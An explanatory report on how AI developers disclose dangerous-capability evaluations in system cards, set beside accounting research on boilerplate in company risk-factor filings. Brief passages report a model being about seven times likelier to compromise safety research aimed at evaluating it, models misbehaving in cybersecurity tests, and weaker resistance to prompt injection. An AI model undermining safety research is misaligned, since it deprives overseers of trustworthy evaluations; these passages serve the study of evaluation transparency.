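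OpenAI had disclosed the format, so its report would have met an indicator that required only disclosure. But readers needed a warning that the format might hide an improvement, and STREAM requires developers to flag such departures for full credit. OpenAI has a good excuse, because SecureBio published its recommendation after the o3 report came out. The early version of the test also had slightly different questions, so the drop from 59% to 44% doesn't cleanly measure how much harder the new format is. The gap between the two models under the same conditions is the more reliable finding. OpenAI had shown that it could explain such choices well, since the same report clearly described how it had turned another test, on laboratory protocols, from multiple choice into open-ended questions.

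Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores on six tests with those of earlier Gemini models, but not with those of human experts. The comparison showed that the new model was somewhat better than the old ones, as most new models are. Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores from other published papers to the chart. Gemini outscored the experts on three tests and was plausibly within the margin of error on the other three. A score clearly below the experts' could have helped to rule out a dangerous ability, but Gemini had no such score on any of the six tests.

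One of the six comparisons is unfair to the humans, who took the harder version of the virology test while Gemini took the easier one. The other five still considerably change what the results mean, and they use only numbers that were already public.

### The same three models under other ratings

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation that grades AI companies on safety, surveyed the same reports in July 2025. Its table lists chemical and biological testing as "Yes" for Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta, though the entry for Meta's Llama 4 adds "but no details provided". An indicator that recorded only presence would have given Meta the same score on this item as Anthropic, which had reported more than ten evaluations over 16 pages.

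The institute avoided that by also rating the level of detail, which it called "high" for Anthropic, "moderate" for OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and "minimal" for Meta. STREAM's order is slightly different, with OpenAI's best-reported test meeting a larger share of the criteria than Anthropic's. The two ratings measure different things, since the institute's notes on Anthropic mention the number of evaluations, while Reed and colleagues graded one test at a time. The ratings differ much more for Google DeepMind. The institute called its detail "moderate" and noted human baselines in brackets, but Reed and colleagues found no baselines and counted at most 5 of 19 criteria. The institute had linked to the preview edition of the model card, so the two groups may not have read the same text.

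The Foundation Model Transparency Index scored these model families too. Three of its 2025 indicators cover much the same ground as STREAM.

| Subject | What the Index requires | What Reed and colleagues found |
|---|---|---|
| Risk evaluation | the developer tests for risks before release and publishes the results at release | all three published results, with 26% to 55% of the criteria at least partly met on each report's best test |
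| Reproducibility | code and prompts that let outsiders repeat the risk tests | no report described elicitation well enough to meet the criterion |
| Risk thresholds | the developer discloses its thresholds | Anthropic gave one for each benchmark, but no report stated which results would have reversed its conclusion |

The Index's results are similar. Wan and colleagues found that companies usually disclose risk evaluations but describe the methods in too little detail for outsiders to repeat them. The Index and STREAM are not fully independent, because Rishi Bommasani worked on both, though he took no part in comparing the three reports.

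On all three indicators, Anthropic did at least as well as OpenAI. Across the whole Index, OpenAI earned only two points that Anthropic missed, one for rewarding people who report flaws and one for its policy on keeping and deleting data. Anthropic's result is impressive because, according to Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025), OpenAI had submitted its own report and Anthropic had not. But a reader still could not tell from a shared score of 1 for risk evaluation which company had described its tests better.

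The 2025 indicators require more than a mention. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report* quotes OpenAI's description of how it prepared data for o3, which included "rigorous filtering to maintain data quality and mitigate potential risks", and scores it 0, noting that it had no substantive information about all the processing involved.

A small difference in detail can change the score, as it did for two passages on where training data came from. OpenAI listed public information from the internet, information from partners, and information that users, trainers and researchers "provide or generate". It got 0 because the scorers thought the methods unclear. Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report* gives a 1 to a passage of about the same length on Claude 4. Anthropic distinguished paid contractors from users who had agreed to share their data, and added that it ran its own web crawler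 and generated some data itself. This information is still general, but it explains how the company got the data.

Later in 2025, testing and disclosure improved slightly. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report* (2025), more companies were testing for severe risks, and xAI and the Chinese developer Z.ai had disclosed more about how they did so. The reviewers still thought that the tests covered too few risks and had weak validity, and that the outside reviews were far from independent. They also noted that xAI's safety policy had numerical thresholds but did not specify how a breach would lead to safeguards.

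### Who ran the tests, and with what access

STREAM concentrates on how a test worked. *Audit Cards*, by Staufer, Reuel and colleagues (2025), also covers the circumstances: who the evaluators were, what access they had to the model, who chose and paid them, and whether anyone reviewed their work. Staufer, Reuel and colleagues read 20 evaluation reports on leading AI systems, published between October 2023 and February 2025 by developers and outside bodies. They scored each report on nine components, giving 0 for no information, 1 for minimal information and 2 for comprehensive information. Like McCaslin and colleagues, they judged only the reporting, so a report that stated that nobody had reviewed it, and explained why, would have scored 2 for review.

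| Component | Average score (out of 2) |
|---|---|
| Limitations | 1.30 |
| What the evaluators tested | 1.25 |
| How they tested it | 1.15 |
| Reasons for the choice of methods | 1.10 |
| Review and communication | 1.10 |
| Who the evaluators were | 0.75 |
| Assumptions | 0.56 |
| Access and resources | 0.35 |
| Integrity (how evaluators were chosen and paid) | 0.15 |
| All nine | 0.86 |

Thirteen of the 20 reports contained nothing on access and resources, and none covered them comprehensively. This is a serious gap, because an evaluator given two days with a model that refuses dangerous questions may find little even if the model has dangerous capabilities. Seventeen reports contained nothing about how the evaluators were selected and paid. Outside bodies did no better on this than developers, and all seven reports by Apollo Research, METR and the UK government's AI institute scored 0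 for integrity.

Limitations had the highest average score, but the scores don't show how much the discussions differed in substance. Eighteen reports acknowledged some limitations, ten of them only minimally. The report on Cohere's Aya model had specific paragraphs on prompting, languages and whether others could repeat the work. OpenAI's system card for o1 discussed only limits on what the company could test, such as classified information, not weaknesses in its procedures. A scorer who asked only whether a report discusses limitations would have given both reports a 1.

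Reporting also varied within Google DeepMind. Its four documents averaged 1.00, 0.67, 0.56 and 1.44, and the last was the highest score among all 20 documents. The company could evidently report thoroughly but did not always do so.

### Anthropic's 2026 system cards

In June 2026 Anthropic released one model as Fable 5 for the public and, with some safeguards removed, as Mythos 5 for vetted partners. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for both is over 300 pages long, and its section on biological weapons contains much of what Reed and colleagues had found missing a year earlier. For most of the automated tests, Anthropic gives both the score and the level at which it would consider the score notable.

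| Test | Notable if | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Two long virology tasks | above 0.80 | 0.77 and 0.91 |
| Virology Capabilities Test | at or above the expert average of 0.221 | 0.56 |
| Designing DNA that gets past suppliers' screening | it evades at least one screening method for all 10 pathogens | 2 of 10 pathogens |
| Predicting the properties of RNA sequences | average above the 75th percentile of human participants | above the 90th percentile |

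Among the older results, o3 had already scored about twice the expert average in the recommended format of the same virology test.

Anthropic also comments on results that a reader might misinterpret. Mythos 5's score of 0.77 would look reassuring on its own, because it is below both the cut-off and the 0.81 scored by Mythos Preview, previously Anthropic's most capable model. Anthropic explains that Mythos 5 writes shorter answers and skips small steps that the marking scheme rewards, and doesn't consider the lower score a real loss of ability. Companies rarely argue against a number that favours them, so this passage is more credible.

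The RNA test has a human baseline of 57 people from the top of the US job market for machine learning in biology. Anthropic first gave Mythos 5 eight attempts. It then repeated the test with more generous elicitation, letting the model study eight earlier attempts and giving it 24 hours and two million tokens. The model improved on every measure except the accuracy of its predictions across all sequences. The comparison gives readers some evidence of how far the ordinary score understates what the model can do.

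Other parts would still lose marks under STREAM. Anthropic gives no sample question for the virology and DNA tests, and it refers readers to its earlier system cards for the details, which earns nothing under the single-document rule. It ran these tests on an earlier version of the model without refusals. In a footnote, it states that it did not compare this version directly with the final one but expects their abilities to be similar. STREAM accepts a brief estimate of that kind.

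The most important judgement in this part is whether Mythos 5 could replace the rare experts needed to develop a new biological weapon. Anthropic concluded that it could not, but called this "a much less clear and obvious judgment than with previous models". The strongest evidence that it could came from an exercise in which six biologists, each paired with someone skilled in using language models, had 16 hours to plan a defence against an imaginary crop disease. Three of the biologists specialised in plant disease and three were general microbiologists. Two of the three generalist pairs beat every specialist pair. Expert graders estimated that the plans would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI. As evidence that the model could not replace experts, Anthropic cites its weak original ideas and its habit of carrying out plans even after noticing flaws in them.

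Six pairs is a small sample, and Anthropic describes no pairs that worked without the model, so some of the difference could be due to the people. Readers can raise this objection because Anthropic gave the numbers, but they still can't tell what would have changed the decision. Mythos 5 passed the notable level on both kinds of automated test for new weapons. Anthropic treats those levels as early indicators that are "necessary but insufficient", and does not state what combination of results would have been sufficient. A reader can infer that better original ideas would have counted heavily, but not how much better they would have had to be. Anthropic gives no falsification conditions here, and no company supplied them in spring 2025 either.

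The exercise also shows a limit of STREAM, whose first version covers benchmarks but excludes studies of people working with a model. Anthropic based its closest decision largely on such studies. A developer could meet all of STREAM's criteria for its benchmarks while giving only two sentences to its most important evidence.

The June card is long and detailed, but its ratings of the risk from misaligned behaviour are inconsistent. Anthropic rates this risk "low" in the executive summary, but concludes in the detailed section 13 pages later that it "remains very low". Anthropic treats these as different ratings. It later moved from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after its models misbehaved during cybersecurity tests. A reader of the June card alone could not have been sure which rating applied.

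The description of training data has become vaguer. For Claude 4, Anthropic gave a date for its web data (March 2025) and mentioned data from users who had opted in. The corresponding section for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 omits both and refers to "a proprietary mix" of public information, public and private datasets, and data generated by other models.

Anthropic corrects its cards in public, a good practice that few scoring schemes reward. It published its *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview in April, and the next day it added a list of changes at the front, including the removal of a quotation that had come from a different model. In June it disclosed that faulty tool calls had slightly affected its earlier results for Claude Opus 4.8, and it published revised scores.

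### Simula's criticism of the June card

Researchers at Simula, a Norwegian research institute, compared the June card with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google, and summarised the results in *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. Their main complaint about presentation is that Anthropic reported declines in safety "quietly beneath a reassuring headline". They give three examples, which the card's executive summary supports to different degrees.

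The best-supported example comes from tests by the UK AI Security Institute. In these, Mythos 5 was about seven times more likely than older versions to compromise safety research, which means working against attempts to test and evaluate its own behaviour. Anthropic included the finding in the body of the card, but the executive summary omits it and describes the model's behaviour as "roughly comparable" to that of Opus 4.8. Simula's own summary doesn't give the rate of the behaviour, though, and seven times a very small rate could still be small.

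Simula's researchers also found Mythos 5 and its safeguards less effective against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads. Anthropic describes the model as "broadly comparable" to Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview in this respect, with scores between theirs on tests of coding and computer use. It adds that Mythos 5 had the best result yet on an outside benchmark. These accounts can all be true, because a score between those of two earlier models is worse than one and better than the other, and "broadly comparable" fits both. Anthropic could have given the scores in the same space, which would have shown how Mythos 5 compares with each model.

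The criticism is weakest on self-harm. Anthropic states in the executive summary that there were "some regressions" in how the model responds to users who discuss suicide. This follows a sentence saying that the model performs much like earlier ones, but anyone who reads the whole paragraph will see it.

Simula's researchers also objected to a safeguard that lowered the model's performance on some advanced tasks without explicitly telling users. The safeguard appears to be the first version of Anthropic's measure against using Fable 5 to build competing models. Anthropic changed the measure within two days of release and recorded the change at the front of the card. In Anthropic's apps, a request that triggers the safeguard now goes to an older model, and the user gets a notice. Simula's summary does not include a response from Anthropic to any of these points.

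The other main finding is that nobody outside Anthropic could reproduce several of its best results, because they depended on internal software, private methods, large computing budgets or settings that outside users can't get. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that outsiders could not test Mythos 5 at all, because Anthropic had not released it to the public. Fable 5's safeguards sometimes refused a question or passed it to Opus 4.8, so evaluators had to decide whether to count a refusal as a failure or accept the older model's answer. In one of Anthropic's tools, they had to search the logs to find out which model had replied. For a while, outsiders could not test either model, because Anthropic had shut both down to comply with a US export-control order. The shutdown was in effect when Simula published its summary.

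Simula's researchers found similar problems at other companies. OpenAI's documents for GPT-5.5 showed comparable declines in safety, and both OpenAI and Google published results that outsiders could not reproduce. Anthropic disclosed more than either about how its models compared with competitors' and about test questions that had leaked into the training data, but it no longer disclosed some details about the leakage that its earlier cards had included.

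## Boilerplate in company risk factors: definitions, measures and effects

Experts take a long time to read system cards closely, so each study covers only a few documents. Accounting researchers have studied the same problem in tens of thousands of documents, using software that counts words and phrases. Much of their work concerns the annual report, or 10-K, that companies listed on US stock exchanges file with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Since 2005 the SEC has required these reports to include a section on risk factors, "the most significant factors that make the company speculative or risky". In this section, as in a system card, a company describes its own risks in words it chooses and doesn't have to give any figures.

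Critics complain that companies fill the risk factor section with text that could apply to any business. *The benefits of specific risk-factor disclosures* (Hope, Hu and Lu, 2016) gives the example of Eagle Materials, a building materials supplier. In its report for 2009, the company warned briefly that economic and market conditions could affect the value of its pension assets. An SEC reviewer called this "too broad and generic" and wrote that he could not see why the risk was unique to the company.

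### Two senses of the word

Researchers have used "boilerplate" to describe two faults in risk factors. *Are Lengthy and Boilerplate Risk Factor Disclosures Inadequate* (2018), a study of how judges and the SEC assess risk factors, distinguishes non-specific wording, which has few names, dates, amounts or other particulars, from standardised wording, which consists of phrases that many similar companies also use.

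Hope and colleagues illustrate non-specific wording by comparing "One of our geographic segments relies heavily on one supplier", which thousands of companies could write, with "Our China business heavily relies on Microsoft for supply", which very few could.

Risk factors can be specific and still repetitive. Hope and colleagues' example of highly specific writing is the set of risk factors that Williams Controls, a maker of vehicle parts, published in 2007. The company named its five largest customers and gave each one's share of sales for three years, including 17%, 16% and 18% for Volvo. But it also ended paragraph after paragraph with almost the same warning about harm to its profits and "stockholder value".

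Their example of non-specific writing, by the manufacturer Tennant in 2010, has hardly any names or figures. But Tennant disclosed that its products generally cost more than its competitors' and that this might make it hard to compete in a weak economy. An investor could learn something about Tennant from that sentence, although a program that looks for names and numbers would find nothing.

### Measuring non-specific wording

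Hope and colleagues measure how specific a text is with a simple ratio:

specificity = (named people, places and organisations + percentages + sums of money + times + dates) ÷ total words

The Stanford Named Entity Recognizer, a program that picks out names and certain kinds of figures, identifies these items. The average risk-factor section scored 0.054, or about five items per 100 words. This was lower than the average for the rest of the annual report, which supports the complaint that risk factors are unusually vague.

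To test whether the ratio matches human judgement, the researchers divided the sections into fifths by score and drew 19 at random from each. Accounting students, including some doctoral students, then rated how specific the sections were. The average rating rose steadily from the lowest fifth to the highest. Across the 94 ratings received, the correlation with the software's scores was 0.51.

The software's scores account for about 26% of the variation in the students' ratings (the square of the correlation), so the software is a rough substitute for a trained reader. Some of the remaining variation may come from the students, since one may rate a passage "specific" that another rates "fairly vague". As with the Transparency Index's scorers, agreement between the software and the students doesn't show that the measure identifies the most useful text.

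### Measuring standardised wording

The usual measure of standardised wording comes from Lang and Stice-Lawrence (2015), who analysed 87,608 English-language annual reports from 42 countries. They looked for four-word phrases that appeared in 60% to 80% of the reports from a company's home country. They excluded more common phrases because these were mostly harmless connecting words, such as "as a result of", or legally required wording. Their measure is the share of a report's words that are in sentences with at least one of the remaining phrases, and it averaged 7%.

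*Are Lengthy and Boilerplate Risk Factor Disclosures Inadequate* adapts this method to risk factors by using three-word phrases that are common within a company's industry. A sentence counts as standardised if it has at least ten of these phrases, or if they make up at least 10% of all the three-word phrases in it. The measure is then:

standardised share = words in standardised sentences ÷ total words

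The study also measured how non-specific each section was compared with that of the company's closest competitor. The correlation between this measure and the standardised share was 0.22, so each accounts for about 5% of the variation in the other. A company's use of its industry's phrases therefore barely helps predict whether it also leaves out names and figures.

The share of text classed as standardised depends heavily on which phrases the researchers count as common. Dyer, Lang and Stice-Lawrence (2017), in *The evolution of 10-K textual disclosure*, counted four-word phrases that at least 75% of US companies used in a given year, with no upper limit. By that rule, 29% of the median company's words were in boilerplate sentences. The gap between 7% and 29% reflects different rules as well as different countries, so only scores calculated in the same way are comparable.

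Dyer and colleagues studied 75,991 US annual reports from 1996 to 2013. Over that period, the median length rose from about 23,000 words to almost 50,000, the amount of standardised text tripled, and specificity fell almost every year. Risk factors were an important reason for the fall in specificity, while the growth in standardised text came mainly from passages about internal controls, the procedures a company uses to keep its accounts accurate. Dyer and colleagues acknowledge that none of these measures directly captures how useful the text is.

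### Both measures applied to system cards

Three invented passages about a model's hacking ability show how the formulas work. The general passage has almost no content:

> We are committed to the safe development of our models. We conducted extensive testing for cyber risks with internal and external experts. Based on the results of these tests, we implemented appropriate safeguards.

The detailed passage gives a result, a cut-off and some account of the elicitation:

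> In May 2026 the model broke into 3 of 20 test networks, or 15%. We commit to adding safeguards if that rate reaches 25%. Testers turned off the model's refusals and gave it ten attempts and $400 of computing per network.

The benchmark passage is full of test names and scores:

> In our June 2026 evaluations, the model scored 31% on HackTrial (our previous model scored 24%), 22% on PortLadder (20%), 17% on NetMaze (11%) and 9% on CipherYard (6%).

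Suppose that four three-word phrases are common in AI companies' reports: "we are committed", "are committed to", "internal and external" and "implemented appropriate safeguards".

| Passage | Total words | Names, dates and figures that count | Specificity | Words in standardised sentences | Standardised share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | 33 | 0 | 0 | 33 | 100% |
| Detailed | 40 | 4 | 0.10 | 10 | 25% |
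| Benchmark | 31 | 13 | 0.42 | 0 | 0% |

All three sentences of the general passage count as standardised, because at least 10% of the three-word phrases in each are on the list. A sentence of n words has n − 2 three-word phrases, so the ten-word opening sentence has eight, of which two (25%) are listed. The other two sentences have one listed phrase each, out of ten (10%) and nine (11%).

The four items in the detailed passage are "May 2026", "15%", "25%" and "$400". The formula covers percentages and sums of money but not plain numbers, so "3 of 20" and "ten attempts" add nothing to the score. Only the sentence that states the cut-off counts as standardised, because it begins with "We are committed to", yet it may be the most useful of the three. Lang and Stice-Lawrence foresaw this problem and also tried a version that exempted sentences with informative numbers. Their overall conclusions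 stayed the same, but the detailed passage would score 0% under that version.

The benchmark passage has the best score on both measures. Its 13 items are one date, eight percentages and the names of four tests. The formula has no category for tests, so they are counted here as organisations, as software might count them. Without them, the score would still be 0.29, nearly three times that of the detailed passage. The passage shows that the new model is better than the old one at four tests, but it gives little information about whether the model is dangerous. It leaves out whether the model was free to refuse, what tools it had, how many attempts it made, and what score would have led the company to add safeguards.

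Adding some of the missing information would lower the score. Suppose the company added the sentence "Testers turned off its refusals and gave it ten attempts." The sentence has ten words and no items, so specificity would fall from 0.42 (13 items in 31 words) to 0.32 (13 in 41). A developer that wanted a high score would do better to leave the sentence out and name another benchmark.

The standardised share could also penalise an improvement. If every developer agreed to report elicitation in the same wording, those sentences would count as standardised, even though they would make models easier to compare. Dyer and colleagues note that shared wording can make an unusual disclosure easier to spot, and they leave open whether standardised or customised text is better in a given setting. Both formulas can pick out passages like the general one from many documents with little effort, but neither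 can rank the other two passages correctly.

### How investors respond to specific wording

Accounting researchers can check their measures against share prices, because investors trade on what they read. Hope and colleagues studied 14,865 annual reports filed between 2006 and 2011. For each one, they calculated how much the company's share price moved over the three days around the filing, beyond what market-wide movements would explain. They ignored the direction of the move, because a specific disclosure can reveal that a company is safer or riskier than investors had thought.

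Share prices moved slightly more when the risk factors were more specific. An increase of one standard deviation in specificity, a typical difference between companies, was associated with an extra price movement of 0.08 percentage points, compared with an average movement of 4%. Trading volume was also about 2% higher, though the statistical evidence for this was weaker. Dates and sums of money had the clearest effects, while the names of people, places and organisations had no statistically significant effect as a group.

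Hope and colleagues used a placebo test to check whether companies that write specifically are simply the kind whose shares move a lot when they file a report. They gave each company the specificity score of its 2006 report and looked for the same relationship in 2001 to 2004, before the SEC required risk factors. They found none, so a permanent trait of the companies probably doesn't explain the main result. A temporary cause is harder to exclude. For example, a company in the middle of a large lawsuit has more dates and sums to report, and its shares may move more for reasons other than the report's specificity.

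Hope and colleagues found the effect only among companies that reported no research spending, which they took as a sign of low proprietary costs. These costs are the losses a company suffers when competitors learn from what it publishes. Companies with higher research spending also wrote less specific risk factors. AI developers spend heavily on research, so they resemble the companies that showed no effect. But the difference between the two groups was statistically significant only for trading volume, not for share prices, so specific wording may have some effect on the share prices of research-heavy companies too.

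Evidence on standardised wording is less direct. Lang and Stice-Lawrence combined their boilerplate measure with the Fog index, which rates text as harder to read when it has long sentences and long words. Companies that scored high on the combined measure tended to have shares that were harder to trade, fewer analysts following them and fewer institutional investors. When many countries switched to international accounting standards in 2005, companies whose boilerplate and Fog scores rose most gained less from the change. Because the measure is combined, these results don't separate the effects of shared phrases from those of difficult prose. Lang and Stice-Lawrence also warn that it is hard to infer causes from their data.

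### What a market reaction can show

A share price that moves after a filing is evidence that people with money at stake learned something they considered important. This is an advantage over a scoring scheme, in which a rater decides what should matter to readers. But a market reaction shows how far investors revised their estimates of a company's value, while informativeness, as defined earlier, is how far a careful reader should revise an estimate of the risk. The two can differ for several reasons.

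A weak share price reaction is poor evidence that a disclosure is uninformative, because investors may already know its contents. If newspapers reported a lawsuit in March, a full account of it in the annual report in April may not move the price, although it would be very informative to someone who had missed the news.

Investors may also be reacting to other parts of the annual report, since companies file the risk factors together with the rest of it. Hope and colleagues adjusted for the length of the report, how specific the rest of it was and how investors had reacted to the company's earnings announcement. These adjustments make the result more credible but cannot account for everything else in the report.

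Investors sometimes overreact to a vivid detail or misread a technical one, so even a strong reaction can be mistaken. They also care about a risk mainly for its effect on the company's value. If a model could help someone start an epidemic, most of the harm would fall on people who own no shares in its developer. A disclosure about that danger might greatly change a health official's estimate of the risk but barely move the share price.

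Hope and colleagues' study of financial analysts avoids some of these problems because it compares judgements with later outcomes. Since 2007 the bank Morgan Stanley has required its analysts to give a main forecast of a company's share price 12 months ahead, plus a higher value if things go well and a lower one if they go badly. The gap between the high and low values shows how uncertain the analyst is. Analysts who judge risk well should give wide gaps for companies whose share prices end up far from the main forecast.

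The researchers collected 627 of these assessments from 2007 to 2011, for companies whose risk factors ranked in the most specific or least specific fifth. Wider gaps went with larger forecast errors among companies with specific risk factors, but the researchers could not detect a relationship among companies with vague ones. This is better evidence of informativeness than a price movement, because the analysts' judgements matched outcomes more closely when the text was specific. However, the sample is fairly small and comes from a single bank, and companies that can describe their risks precisely may also have risks that are easier to judge.

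### Information in general language

Vague risk factors can still be informative. Hope and colleagues describe two earlier studies that measured how much companies wrote about risk, but not how specific the writing was. Campbell and co-authors (2014) counted words related to risk, and Kravet and Muslu (2013) counted sentences with words that express uncertainty. Companies with more debt wrote more about debt, and those whose share prices had been more volatile wrote more about company-specific risks. If companies had all copied the same warnings, these counts would have had little connection with each company's circumstances.

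The counts also helped to predict share-price volatility. Campbell and co-authors found that companies with more risk words had more volatile share prices afterwards, even after adjusting for earlier volatility. Kravet and Muslu found that when a company added sentences about uncertainty, its shares were more volatile later and investors traded more heavily around the filing. *Are Lengthy and Boilerplate Risk Factor Disclosures Inadequate* cites later work by Gaulin (2017), who found that risk factors can predict harmful events at particular companies.

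Which risks a company discusses, and at what length, is therefore informative even when each sentence is general. The same is true of system cards. If a developer used to give one paragraph to sabotage by its models and now gives it ten pages, readers have a reason to look more closely, whatever the quality of the prose. But they can't tell from the added length alone whether the danger has grown or the developer has become more careful.

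Volatility is also an imperfect test of whether these warnings were accurate. Kravet and Muslu concluded that longer risk disclosures make investors see a company as riskier, so the text may cause some of the volatility it appears to predict. This objection applies less to Gaulin's result, because he looked at events at the companies themselves.

Risk-factor disclosures may be becoming less useful to investors. *Are Lengthy and Boilerplate Risk Factor Disclosures Inadequate* cites Beatty, Cheng and Zhang (2018), who found that the market's response to unexpected risk-factor disclosures had weakened. This fits the sample of Hope and colleagues, in which companies added specific details between 2006 and 2011 but added other words faster. Investors may have stopped paying attention as the sections grew. They may also have found the same information elsewhere, which would have weakened the market's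 response even if the disclosures had not got worse.

### Experiments with lay investors

In an experiment, researchers can change the wording of a risk and keep everything else the same, which is impossible with real companies. Arikan (2021), in *The effect of boilerplate language on nonprofessional investors’ judgments*, asked 170 people to consider investing in an imaginary online travel agency that faced strong competition. Some read a specific warning that named two rival agencies and mentioned that one competitor had begun to advertise on television. Others read a general warning about rivals with more money and better-known brands. Half of the participants had seen a magazine article about competition in the industry before they read the warning.

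The specific warning made people who had read the article see more risk and want to invest less than the general warning did, but the wording made no detectable difference to people who had not read the article. Everyone then learned that the company had lost customers to competitors and that its revenue and share price had fallen. Those who had read the general warning were more surprised than those who had read the specific one, and their opinion of the managers' credibility fell further.

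The difference in surprise suggests that the specific warning prepared people better. But the general warning, taken literally, covered a wider range of threats, so a careful reader had no obvious reason to think the risk was smaller. Arikan attributes the effect partly to vividness, since it is easier to imagine a named competitor advertising on television than an unnamed one improving its brand. Investors in real markets may respond the same way, in which case some of the reaction that Hope and colleagues measured came from how memorable the details were rather than from how much investors learned.

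*Fruitless effort* (Miao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports the experiments closest to a system card's account of its safeguards, because they tested descriptions of how a company manages its risks rather than descriptions of the risks themselves. Lay investors read a specific description, a generic one or none. The specific description made them judge the investment more favourably than no description did, while the generic one had a negligible effect. In a second experiment, the extra length of the specific description did not explain the result. A presence indicator would give the generic description full marks, even though it barely changed these investors' judgements.

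The effect of specific wording on investors depends on what it describes. Yoo and Tan (2025), in *How Causal Focus and Specificity in Risk Factor Disclosures Jointly Affect Investor Judgments*, found that more specific wording made people more willing to invest when a disclosure focused on a risk's causes, because the risk seemed more knowable. When the disclosure focused on consequences, more specific wording made the risk seem less knowable and people less willing to invest. A company could therefore make investors more comfortable by being precise about what might go wrong and vague about how much damage would follow. With a dangerous AI model, the extent of the damage may be what readers most need to know.

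Readers can also miss specific information in a long document. The SEC now requires a two-page summary from companies whose risk factors exceed 15 pages. A study summarised in the American Accounting Association's *Connecting the Dots* tested such a summary with 100 lay investors, who spent about 20 minutes on an adapted annual report. The summary had no detectable effect on how risky they thought the company was. When the researchers added links between each risk and the related figures in the accounts, readers saw more risk where the figures justified it. In a separate test, the links made no significant difference to 92 professional investors, who may already have been making those connections.

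## Why companies keep writing general risk language

Companies have kept writing long, general risk sections even though officials have asked for specific risk factors for decades. Lawmakers wrote in 1995 that boilerplate warnings should not earn a company legal protection for its forecasts, and the SEC's rule on risk factors discourages generic ones. Investors also seem to respond more to specific wording.

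Paul Atkins, who supported the 2005 rule as an SEC commissioner and now chairs the agency, said in the speech *SEC Chair Atkins Discusses the Rise of Texas as a Delaware Rival* that he and his colleagues had expected two or three pages on "what keeps management up at night". Risk factors are now, on average, one of the longest parts of an annual report. When the SEC began requiring summaries of long sections in 2020, some companies may have cut their text, but many more kept it and added a summary on top. Atkins called the result "disclosure written by lawyers for lawyers" and asked whether its main purpose is to inform investors or to defend the company in court.

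### Warnings as legal protection

A company that forecasts higher sales may be wrong, and shareholders who lose money may sue. Since 1995 US law has given companies a safe harbour, a rule that shields them from liability if they meet certain conditions. It applies to forward-looking statements, such as financial projections and plans for future products. Under the U.S. Code's *Application of safe harbor for forward-looking statements*, a company is not liable for such a statement in a private lawsuit if any one of these holds:

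- the company labelled the statement as forward-looking and added "meaningful cautionary statements" about important factors that could make the results differ
- the statement was immaterial, meaning too minor to matter to investors
- the shareholders cannot prove that an executive made or approved the statement knowing that it was false

Good warnings are valuable to a company because they can end a lawsuit early. Cazier, McMullin and Treu explain in *Are Lengthy and Boilerplate Risk Factor Disclosures Inadequate* that courts typically dismiss a claim if the warnings were adequate, without asking what the managers knew. A company with inadequate warnings may have to do a costly search of its internal documents before it can get the case dismissed.

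The 2005 mandate gave many companies this protection largely as a side effect. *The Unintended Benefit of the Risk Factor Mandate of 2005* (Huang, Shen and Zang, 2018) studied companies that had published no risk factors until the SEC required them. Compared with other companies, these became more willing to make qualitative forward-looking statements, especially optimistic ones. The change was larger where managers had more to gain from the safe harbour, which supports the paper's explanation that managers had become less afraid of lawsuits. Outsiders also became better informed, partly because of the extra statements. A warning with little content can therefore lead a company to disclose other things, but it does so by meeting a legal standard and may not itself be useful to investors.

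### What judges and the SEC object to

Cazier and his co-authors tested whether officials treat general wording more favourably. In the 2018 working version of their study, they read 409 rulings on whether a company's warnings were adequate for the safe harbour. Judges accepted the warnings in 264 and rejected them in 145.

| Reasons for accepting the warnings | Times cited | Reasons for rejecting them | Times cited |
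|---|---|---|---|
| They met the legal requirement to warn investors | 94 | They left out an important risk | 51 |
| They were specific or tailored to the company | 57 | They left out facts and so misled readers | 46 |
| They included the risk that came true | 56 | No warning accompanied the forecast | 35 |
| No clear explanation | 47 | They were too vague | 35 |
| They were long or numerous | 30 | They presented something already happening as a mere risk | 20 |
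| They resembled wording that earlier courts had accepted | 13 | Other | 12 |

Judges reject warnings more often for leaving something out than for being vague. General wording helps a company because it covers more events. Suppose a company forecasts 20% growth and misses it because a port closes. A warning that "disruption to our supply chain could reduce sales" covers the closure, while "our chip supplier in Taiwan may run short of capacity" tells investors more but doesn't cover it.

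The researchers then looked for statistical patterns in 144 lawsuits filed from 2006 onwards, which involved 231 annual reports (246 in the study's tables). They also studied SEC comment letters, in which the agency's staff ask a company to correct or explain part of a filing. Companies received a letter about their risk factors in 1,607 of the 33,725 company-years in that sample, or 4.8%.

| Feature of the risk factors | Chance that a judge finds them inadequate | Chance of an SEC letter about them |
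|---|---|---|
| Longer | lower | no clear difference |
| Less specific | lower | no clear difference after adjusting for standardised wording |
| More standardised | no clear difference | lower |

The largest difference was in court, where judges were about 13.7 percentage points less likely to reject the warnings of a company at the 75th percentile for vagueness than those of a company at the 25th. The same difference in percentile for length was associated with a 7.6-point drop, though the evidence for length became weaker once the researchers adjusted for the topics covered. These rulings matter to companies because, in the study's full set of cases since 1996, the odds of dismissal were about a seventh as high when the judge found the warnings inadequate.

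Vague wording helped companies mainly by leaving out the names of people, places and organisations, and much less by leaving out figures. Investors in Hope and colleagues' study, by contrast, responded most clearly to dates and sums of money. The two studies used different samples, but together they suggest that companies could give investors more figures without weakening their legal defence much.

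For the SEC, standardised wording mattered. A company at the 75th percentile for standardised wording was about half a percentage point less likely to get an SEC letter than one at the 25th, a small effect equal to roughly one letter in ten. The effect appeared only for phrases common within a company's own industry, not for those common across the whole market. Cazier and his co-authors attribute this to the SEC's reviewers specialising by industry, which means they learn what a normal filing looks like from a company's competitors.

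In the 200 letters that the researchers read closely, reviewers asked companies 84 times to be more specific about something already disclosed, 57 times to add a risk and only 7 times to remove one. Yet companies with vague disclosures were no more likely to get a letter. The researchers suggest that reviewers pick out a filing because it differs from its peers, and ask for detail only once they are reading it closely. If so, a company that wants to avoid attention has good reason to copy its competitors and almost no reason to shorten its list of risks.

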